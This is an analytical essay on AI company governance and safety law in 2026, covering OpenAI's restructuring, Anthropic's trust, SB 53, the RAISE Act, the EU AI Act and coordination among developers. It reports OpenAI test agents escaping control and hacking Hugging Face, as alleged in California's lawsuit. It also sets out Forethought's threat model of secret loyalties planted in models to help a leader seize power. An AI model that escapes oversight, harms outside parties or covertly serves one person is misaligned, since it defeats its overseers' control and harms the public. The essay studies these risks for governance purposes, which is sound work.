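On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever, a director, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman was back within five days. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors before his return. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had fired him, lost their seats (Fortune, 2026).

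The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not run a company whose staff and investors rejected the decision. Even people who shared its concerns changed sides. 凤凰网's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese account based on the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, reports that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had told the board about problems with Altman's management. She was then the first to sign the employees' letter demanding his return, and Sutskever signed it too.

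The board's vague explanation probably hurt its case. Weingast argued that people resist a president together when they can all see which limit he has broken. OpenAI's staff heard only that Altman had been less than candid about something. In 2026 Murati testified that Altman had once told her, wrongly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). A specific accusation like that might have won the board more support, although employees also had their jobs and equity to protect.

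### What the attorneys general required

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control and turn the nonprofit into a minority shareholder that funded charitable work. But OpenAI was a Delaware charity with assets in California, so it had to deal with the attorneys general of both states. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes the beneficiaries in this case as "all of humanity". Both officials pressed OpenAI to change the plan.

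On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed a different restructuring, which made its business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the ordinary equity and special "Class N" shares that control the board. Delaware's announcement and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the main conditions.

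- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or weaken the rights of the Class N shares.
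- The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a new mission, a change of control or the loss of its sole right to appoint directors.

In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor 2025), OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, called the result of the company's restructuring the strongest "mission-focused governance in the industry". *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the plan, calls it a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal but a significant downgrade from the old structure, in which the nonprofit managed the business directly.

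The coalition also points out that shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation's ordinary shares make removal difficult. If votes are proportional to shares and the Foundation votes its 26 percent against a removal, about 90 percent of the remaining shares must support it. Bracy (2026) explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell those shares and still control the board through Class N. It would then lose this protection against removals but would still choose the replacements.

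The restructuring abolished the profit caps. It left the nonprofit better off if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but worse off in the extreme case for which OpenAI designed the caps. The nonprofit reportedly held about 2 percent of the old company, plus everything above the caps. Suppose the caps limited everyone else to a total of $1 trillion (an invented figure, because OpenAI has not disclosed the details). If OpenAI were worth $500 billion, the nonprofit's old stake would be worth $10 billion and its new one $130 billion. If OpenAI were worth $4 trillion, the old stake would be worth about $3 trillion and the new one about $1 trillion.

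Another change makes the chief executive harder to dismiss. A simple majority of the nonprofit's board could once remove him. Bylaws from October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, according to an expert witness for Musk cited in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). If there are nine such directors, that means six votes instead of five. The Foundation could still replace directors who refused to dismiss him, but that would take longer. Supermajority rules in constitutions usually make it harder for leaders to remove limits on their power, but this one weakens the directors' check on the chief executive.

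### OpenAI's first year under the new rules

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had "formally requested a delay" of models twice, that its questions had delayed others, and that it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026) finds this encouraging. His testimony also partly answers Robert Weissman, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because nothing showed it had ever imposed its values on the business. But Kolter did not say how long the delays lasted or why the committee wanted them, so outsiders can't judge how much OpenAI gave up.

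The committee can act only on what it knows. In June 2026 OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test they were running, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents hacked Hugging Face in July. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company.

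According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a highly critical review, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's deadline for adding a director who was not on the company's board. He also joined the safety committee and, according to the OpenAI Foundation, can observe the company's board but not vote on it.

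Christiano criticized OpenAI even as he joined its board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He asked people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

The stop-and-assist promise has become less certain. California requires the company to publish the 2018 charter, and Delaware's announcement says the company will use the charter's principles. But in April 2026 Altman published five new principles that leave the promise out (*Our principles*, Altman 2026). He pledges to resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few" and expects periods of collaboration with other AGI projects, but he does not promise to stop competing with them. By June, OpenAI was saying that these five principles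 guide its work (OpenAI 2026).

OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the promise, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the promise still stands. The promise may soon matter in practice. Christiano notes that OpenAI has predicted AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. If OpenAI is that close, a rival months behind could have better-than-even odds of reaching AGI within two years. OpenAI could still reply that it expects to reach AGI first, or that the rival is not careful enough.

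Musk, who runs a competitor, tried to enforce OpenAI's original purpose in court, claiming that the company had illegally betrayed its nonprofit founding. In May 2026 a jury rejected his $150 billion lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and the new structure remained in place. The trial still produced useful information, including Kolter's account of the delays, Murati's testimony and the analysis of the new bylaws.

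### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic built its check into the company without first going through a public board crisis. In 2023, it described the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees held a special class of shares that let them elect one of the company's five directors at first, and would let them elect a majority as time passed and the company raised more money. They would also choose their own successors.

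A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe, because the trust was an experiment that might go wrong. It said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but its 2023 description did not include the percentages.

In November 2026 Anthropic began selling shares to the public. Stokel-Walker reports that the trust can appoint a majority of directors, while the founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. The founders' majority could protect the trust from investors who want fewer safety rules. If the 2023 failsafe still applies and the founders' shares count towards it, no supermajority can form without the founders.

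The founders' 50.1 percent of the votes would also help them if they turned against the trust. If changing the trust took 75 percent of all votes, they would need another 24.9 points, or about half of the votes they don't hold. Outside shareholders might well agree if they thought the trust was costing them money.

The board can rewrite Anthropic's safety policy after consulting the trust, without needing its approval, so the trust acts mainly through the directors it picks. If the trustees disliked the new version, they would have to replace directors, and by then the company might have trained or released the model in question. The board voted unanimously in February to drop the pause commitment, but the trustees may have agreed with that decision, so the vote doesn't show how strong the trust is.

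### Can those who gain from weaker rules weaken them?

Under a no-benefit rule, people in power gain nothing from loosening their own limits. The table shows whether the main controls at both companies meet this standard.

| Control | Who can weaken it | What they might gain |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation's power to appoint OpenAI's directors | The Foundation's board, after notifying California | Nine of its eleven members also direct the company |
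| OpenAI's stop-and-assist promise | OpenAI, by how it interprets the promise | It could stay in the race |
| The trust's power to elect Anthropic's directors | A supermajority of shareholders, under the 2023 terms | Possibly higher profits |
| Anthropic's safety policy | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust | Fewer delays for the company they direct |

OpenAI's removal of its profit caps fails this test most clearly. The nonprofit's board had to approve the restructuring, and investors who had accepted a cap gained the right to unlimited returns. A no-benefit rule would have kept the caps on money already invested and changed the terms only for new investors. OpenAI could still have raised money on the new terms, although existing investors would surely have objected.

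The attorneys general are better placed to enforce the rules because they don't profit from OpenAI's growth. California's agreement lasts until both sides consent in writing to end it, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. But the 21-day notice doesn't let California veto a plan by the Foundation to give up its control. California would have those three weeks to persuade the Foundation not to, or to go to court.

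Some directors also have outside business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, whom OpenAI appointed to both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that Altman, who is also a director, holds more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI. These ties make it harder for outsiders to trust decisions they can't see, though they don't show that any director has made a bad one.

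### Rules against seizing power

Most of these controls address a conflict between profit and safety, but a leader who wanted to seize power would pose a different problem. Forethought worries particularly about secret loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve the law and its users but covertly serves one person. A chief executive could order the AI systems that do the company's research to build such a loyalty into the next model. That model could pass it on to its successors, and no other human would have to know. Researchers have built small-scale examples of models that hide a goal until they can act on it.

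Forethought wants developers to train their research systems to refuse any request to insert a secret loyalty or bypass security, whoever makes it. It also wants auditors to inspect the training data and code as well as the finished model, and several independent groups to test whether models follow their published rules. Without such detailed safeguards, an ordinary business decision could leave a gap. In one of Forethought's scenarios, managers reject stricter ethical limits as bad for productivity and train an AI engineer to follow any legal instruction, so it will insert a secret loyalty if doing so is legal.

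Forethought also recommends that developers disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties. A leader who alone controls a system that is far better than people at hacking or political strategy could outmanoeuvre everyone meant to restrain him. If the board, regulators and rivals have similar systems, he loses that advantage. But each additional user could also misuse the capability or let it leak.

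OpenAI's current structure only partly addresses these dangers. The safety committee can halt a release, but someone plotting to take power might never release the model they were using. The committee also has a broader right to approve safety and security decisions, which might include the internal use of models, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the scope of that right.

Forethought argues that protections are useful even if a leader could remove them, because they may keep the leader from ever seeing a clear opportunity and are harder to remove when they impose little burden and people understand the reasons for them. It also argues that even powerful people should want strong protections while they don't know who will come out ahead. This gives developers a reason to agree on rules early, since a company far ahead has much less to fear from its rivals.

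### Written principles and divided authority

*The Enlightened Absolutists* argues that principles cannot restrain a company that writes, interprets and enforces them itself. Its author, a political economist who has helped design oversight for Meta, examines the "constitution" that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to resist illegitimate concentrations of power, even by Anthropic. But the company can rewrite the document or retrain Claude whenever it likes. The essay compares this arrangement to the rule of Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose tolerant reforms depended on his character because no institution could make his successors keep them.

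The alternative is to divide authority among people who each have a reason to defend their share. The essay draws on Douglass North and Barry Weingast's account of England after 1688. Earlier kings had often changed the terms of their loans, so lenders charged them high interest. After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change taxes or loan terms, and Parliament could credibly threaten to remove a king. In return, Parliament committed to funding the state. The arrangement needed no outside enforcer because both sides did better by keeping to it.

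As a first step, the essay proposes that Anthropic create an outside board of five to seven members to guard against dictatorship by a company, a government or an AI. A contract would guarantee the board access to safety tests and internal deliberations. The board could delay any deployment by 90 days for an independent review, by its own vote or in response to an employee petition. Anthropic could make the offer conditional on OpenAI and Google DeepMind accepting something equivalent.

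This would give employees some of the formal power they now lack. But the plan has a weakness when compared with the English case, where a king who cheated Parliament risked losing money he would need again the following year. According to the essay, a company with real outside checks would win the trust of researchers and the public, but researchers who have already joined may be slow to leave if it later weakens those checks. The board would be stronger if it also controlled something the company repeatedly needs, such as access to computing power. Ninety days is a long time when leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would probably insist on the condition about its rivals.

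### When the outside controller is wrong

Giving outsiders more power helps only if they use it well. People still disagree about whether OpenAI's directors were right to fire Altman. If they were wrong, a board with enough power to make his dismissal permanent could have prevented a serious mistake from being corrected.

Outsiders can also have their own interests, or come to share the company's. The Foundation received a warrant that gives it more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the Foundation's safety committee towards speed. California's agreement with OpenAI records the company's promise to keep its headquarters in the state and includes praise for the jobs it creates, which might make a future attorney general reluctant to confront it.

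Government control is also dangerous. Forethought lists heads of state and military officials, alongside the leaders of AI companies, as the people most likely to attempt a coup with AI. In 2026, the Pentagon used its power over Anthropic to demand fewer limits on military use. A government with full control over a developer could demand much more.

These dangers are a reason to let outsiders delay decisions rather than make them. OpenAI's safety committee can block a release but not order one. If it came to share the company's interests, it would stop objecting, and OpenAI would be about as free as if the committee did not exist. By contrast, someone who can appoint the whole board could use the company for their own ends.

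Giving several bodies the power to delay a release makes it harder to capture them all, but it also makes mistaken delays more common. If five bodies each wrongly blocked one safe release in ten, and their errors were independent, together they would block about 41 percent of safe releases. A developer facing that many needless delays would have a good argument for abolishing the checks.

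## What does law add to a voluntary promise?

Laws in California and Europe can now punish an AI developer for breaking its own safety policy or misleading people about it. They do much less to stop the developer from weakening the policy first. The Accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 carries no penalties. A lawsuit can impose costs that a company cannot avoid by rewriting its policy, but only after an accident has caused harm.

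### California makes developers keep their own rules

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has required large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. But the law sets no danger thresholds itself and never requires a pause.

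SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a company is following its framework. A company has a defence if it spoke in good faith and its statement was reasonable at the time.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Even for the smallest company covered, that is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. If holding a model back for a month would lose a developer $200 million (an invented figure), the maximum fine for one violation would be half a percent of that loss, so the fine alone would not make the developer wait. An official finding that the company broke its word might be a stronger deterrent, because customers, staff and investors would no longer have to judge a technical dispute for themselves.

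The law also lets a court decide what a promise means. When The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI relied on its own reading of the text. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI tried to clarify the wording in the safety report it released with the model. Under SB 53, a court could reject such a reading, but The Midas Project cannot bring that case, and the attorney general may choose not to.

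The group made a second accusation in September, saying that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Neither accusation had led to a known penalty under SB 53 by early December.

SB 53 also failed to cover the most serious incident of 2026, the hack of Hugging Face. The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, but other harm generally has to meet the law's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The hack was a serious crime by human standards, but the harm was far below those thresholds. *California's first AI safety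 law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers this gap a mistake.

SB 53 gives safety staff some of the protection they otherwise lack. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their firing, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Reports to private evaluators such as METR are not covered, so the law apparently would not protect the kind of contact that Tomek Korbak says OpenAI fired him for.

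### How a company can lawfully weaken its promise

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its current framework, but the developer can change that framework at any time. It must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

Suppose a framework forbids releasing a model above a threshold without a particular safeguard. On 1 March the developer raises the threshold. On 2 March it releases a model that exceeds the old threshold, and on 31 March it publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change. The 30-day rule permits this. The developer must also publish a report with the model describing how it followed its framework, so outsiders might learn of the change sooner, but still too late to object before the release.

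The law does not require the justification to be good. It also doesn't define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) points out. This leaves developers a lot of room to decide which changes count, which matters because they have failed to fully announce about two-thirds of the material changes in their frameworks.

A developer can also keep its boldest promises out of the document that the law enforces. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and a separate, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally from the voluntary policy. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months and did not prevent this. The ban on misleading statements applies to what Anthropic says about either document, so it could not have kept advertising the pause after quietly abandoning it, but it was free to abandon it openly.

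Legal backing may even make companies promise less. A company that writes "we will halt development" risks a fine if it carries on, so it has a reason to write "we may consider halting" instead, which carries almost no risk. California could limit this by demanding more specific frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices the state still has to make in implementing the law.

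A no-benefit rule would address the timing problem more directly, because a developer could not use a weaker framework to release a model it had already trained. The drawback is that a developer that mistakenly set a threshold much too low would have to keep it for one more model.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The final version is closer to California's law. It requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*).

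New York also cut the maximum penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the attorney general can now seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million. New York's law is still stricter than California's in two respects. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York's law also lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office could in principle settle questions that California's law leaves open, such as which changes to a framework are material.

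The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to satisfy the Act by other means.

Signatories must keep a changelog that explains how and why they have updated their frameworks, and they must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The regulator therefore sees the complete new text quickly, though the public may not. A developer that weakens its framework must still meet the duties in the Act, which it cannot amend. This is the main advantage of the European approach over California's, where most of a developer's duties come from the framework it wrote itself.

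The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can demand information, test models and restrict their sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the limit is €600 million, which could plausibly exceed the cost of a short delay. The Commission gained the power to impose these fines only in August 2026, so it is too early to know how willing it is to fine a large American company.

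### When a broken promise is deception

Consumer-protection laws are much older than any AI law and apply to promises that no AI law covers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can act against businesses that deceive the public. California's Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and a court may find many violations in one misleading campaign. If it counted one for each of 100,000 customers, the maximum penalty would be $250 million.

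Deception laws punish companies for misleading people, not for changing their minds. If a company sincerely promises in January to pause and announces in June that it no longer will, it has probably deceived nobody. It has deceived people if it never intended to pause, or if it keeps citing the promise after dropping it. So these laws give developers a reason to announce when they drop a promise, which many of them have done badly, but little reason to keep the promise.

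The table compares the main laws.

| Law | What it forbids | Who can seek penalties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Breaking one's own framework, or misleading people about it | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Breaking one's own framework | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Failing to assess and reduce serious risks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
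| California's Unfair Competition Law | Unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices | The attorney general and some local prosecutors | $2,500 per violation |

Florida has already used this kind of law against OpenAI. Its Attorney General sued the company in June 2026, partly under the state's ban on deceptive and unfair trade practices. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT while knowing it was harmful to users. The suit names Altman personally, which may worry a chief executive more than a fine paid by the company. But the case concerns the safety of a consumer product, not a commitment to hold back development.

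### A promise to the White House

The six companies that signed the Accord on 29 September 2026 were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed to four layers of control:

- technical safety controls on their models
- an internal team that monitors model safety
- an external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that reviews compliance.

The commitments are meant to be "morally binding". The Accord has no penalties, and at first it had no dates either.

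President Trump put a task force called the Super Intelligence Force in charge of the subject. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The warning came with no new power to punish developers.

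On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the task force had agreed with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene independent directors to check compliance |

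The dates make the Accord easier to enforce through publicity, because anyone will be able to ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But a deadline didn't ensure compliance with the Seoul commitments. Eight of the twenty signatories still had no safety framework ten months after theirs had passed. The Accord has fewer signatories, and they made their promise to a government that buys their products and can put pressure on them in other ways.

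Companies could meet the deadlines without restraining themselves much. Stan points out that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish, so a company could hire one in December and receive no findings for a year. The standards due in January are internal. The companies have agreed only to aim for a meeting of the board committee. None of the five items requires a company to delay a model if the auditor, the safety team or the committee finds a problem.

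The FTC chairman's role in the task force could matter more than the deadlines, because his agency enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. If a company told the public it had met the Accord's standards when it had not, the FTC could treat that statement as deceptive even though the Accord is voluntary. But the FTC would have to be willing to act against companies its chairman is negotiating with.

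### Suing after an accident

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face hack and similar incidents. The state had subpoenaed the company on 29 September, the day OpenAI signed the Accord, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Hundreds of agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. The state says that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents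 more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of obstructing the investigation.

The complaint's title page cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, and does not mention SB 53. A public nuisance is, roughly, conduct that endangers or obstructs the community, so the state could win on that claim even if OpenAI had never promised anything. The claim under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled the public depends much more on what the company said. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured people that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies.

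OpenAI's safety assurances have therefore become evidence against it. This gives other developers a reason to keep their promises, or to make fewer of them. A company's lawyers may well prefer fewer promises, because nobody can sue over an assurance the company never gave.

California is suing both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, which the state had relied on a year earlier to keep the company safe. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that the state wants money and a court order to stop the allegedly risky activities. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has identified. The case is at its first stage, and the allegations are unproven.

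Other states may follow. A coalition of attorneys general has told OpenAI in writing that its actions may have violated consumer-protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

The threat of being sued for harm is harder to escape than SB 53, because a company cannot reduce its liability for a nuisance by editing its framework. But the threat works badly for the disasters that pause commitments are meant to prevent. If an accident would do $300 billion of damage and the company responsible could pay no more than $100 billion, the company would bear at most a third of the loss and would have too little reason to prevent the accident. After a bad enough accident, there might also be no functioning court to hear the case.

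### Do promises prepare the way for law or delay it?

Karnofsky thinks voluntary promises prepare the way for regulation by letting companies try out a practice and governments learn what works before legislators require it of everyone. The best evidence for this view is SB 53, which made safety frameworks compulsory. In the law's opening findings, the California Legislature noted that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently enough to protect the public.

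The bill's familiar requirements probably helped it become law. The state Senate passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version. A year before, he had vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill by the same senator. Illinois has since passed a similar law, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among the states on published safety frameworks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports this approach as a starting point, arguing that compulsory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments while the technology changes too fast for more specific rules.

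The opposing argument is that a public promise lets politicians claim they have dealt with a problem and lets companies say a law is unnecessary. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from AI companies together with a plan to pursue "bipartisan legislation", according to the fact sheet in AGORA. More than three years later, Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Opponents blocked an AI bill in the Senate on 29 September 2026, the day the companies signed the Accord.

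That coincidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the Accord stopped the bill. CSIS attributes the federal government's resistance mainly to fear that regulation would slow AI development, and that fear long predates the Accord. Not all of the companies oppose a law, either. Barmann notes that OpenAI and Anthropic support a comprehensive bill that is still before Congress. To show that promises delay law, we would need cases in which legislators were ready to act and dropped a bill because of a promise. California, New York and Illinois all legislated after companies had made their promises, which is evidence against a strong version of the claim.

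Voluntary promises seem to have affected what laws require more than whether they pass. California and New York required roughly what the leading companies already did. Legislators removed independent audits from SB 53 before passing it, and New York replaced its ban on certain releases with duties modelled on California's. Neither state has required a developer to pause. Audits have since returned as a voluntary promise in the Accord. If audits become routine, legislators may find them easier to require, which would support Karnofsky's view. If companies use them to argue that no law is needed, that would support his critics.

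### The threat from federal law

State laws can back a company's promise only as long as federal law allows it. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. President Trump argued that 50 different sets of rules would make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. That December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law by himself.

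SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer. A future contract like the one the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic could therefore exempt a company from part of the law if the two strictly conflicted.

A national standard based on SB 53, which some people propose as a fix for differing rules, could become outdated. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that Congress can take years to update a law even when everyone agrees it needs updating. California must review SB 53's key definitions every year, and its legislature can amend them fairly easily. A federal version would need an agency with the power to change which companies and incidents it covers. Without one, Congress would lock in a modest set of duties as the technology outgrew them.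 If the federal law also overrode stricter state laws, anything beyond those duties would again depend on what developers chose to promise.

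## Do promises hold better when rivals or states make them together?

The main argument against promising alone is that a careless rival will take the lead. A joint promise answers that argument, but it holds only if each side can tell in time whether the other is keeping it, or if neither side much wants what it has given up. For almost three years the Soviet Union observed a halt to nuclear tests, which were easy to detect, but for well over a decade it secretly broke a ban on biological weapons that had no inspections. In September 2026 the leaders of four major AI developers endorsed slower development. Over the next twelve weeks some of them let in outside evaluators, but the four announced no shared limit on the pace of development.

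### Why holding back alone is the worst position

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. The payoffs in the table are invented.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both would rather hold back together than race together. But A does better by racing, whatever B does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each.

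Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the economists' term "prisoner's dilemma" to AI developers. In such a dilemma, if one developer alone promises to hold back and keeps its word, its rival still prefers to race, and the first developer ends up with nothing. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its unilateral pause.

The payoffs may be wrong for a developer that thinks a race would probably end in a disaster it could not escape. It might value racing alone at only 2, less than the 3 it gets from joint restraint. It would then hold back if it thought B was more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Some people at the companies seem to see the race this way. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." If the leaders of both companies believed that, each would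 have little reason to cheat but would still need reassurance that the other would hold back.

### How conditions and inspections help

A can instead promise to hold back as long as B does. If A notices immediately when B starts racing, and then races too, B can no longer get 4 and has to choose between 3 and 1, so it holds back.

A might not notice, though. If A has a 50 percent chance of catching B in time, cheating is worth 2.5 to B on average (half of 1 plus half of 4), which is still less than 3. B breaks even on cheating when A's chance of catching it is one in three. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, that chance would have to be 78 percent. Inspections therefore have to be much more reliable when B has more to gain from cheating.

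In its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay if all its close rivals are careful, but without inspections it would struggle to tell whether they are.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from 2023, describes four ways for developers to stop together when tests find a dangerous capability:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
- The developers agree collectively to pause under certain conditions.
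- One auditor tests everybody's models, and all the developers pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

A shared auditor makes cheating easier to detect because the same people inspect every company. A legal penalty lowers the payoff from racing. A penalty of 2 would reduce the payoff to 2 for racing alone and −1 for racing together, so each developer would hold back even if it expected the other to race.

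Rivals that compete for years can also punish cheating later. Suppose each developer gets 3 per round while both hold back. A developer that cheats gets 4 once, then 1 in every later round because its rival never trusts it again. It does better by holding back if it values each round more than a third as much as the one before.

This threat fails if the cheater expects a decisive lead. If one round of racing alone put B permanently ahead, B would get 4 in every round instead of 3, so it would race however patient it was. This is a realistic worry in AI. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. A developer that expects this to continue might think that a few months' lead could become impossible to close.

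### What the four leaders said in September

Calls for AI developers to slow down together had been growing for months. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which said that competition kept any one company from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down. Fortune (2026) notes that the petition did not ask any company to slow down yet.

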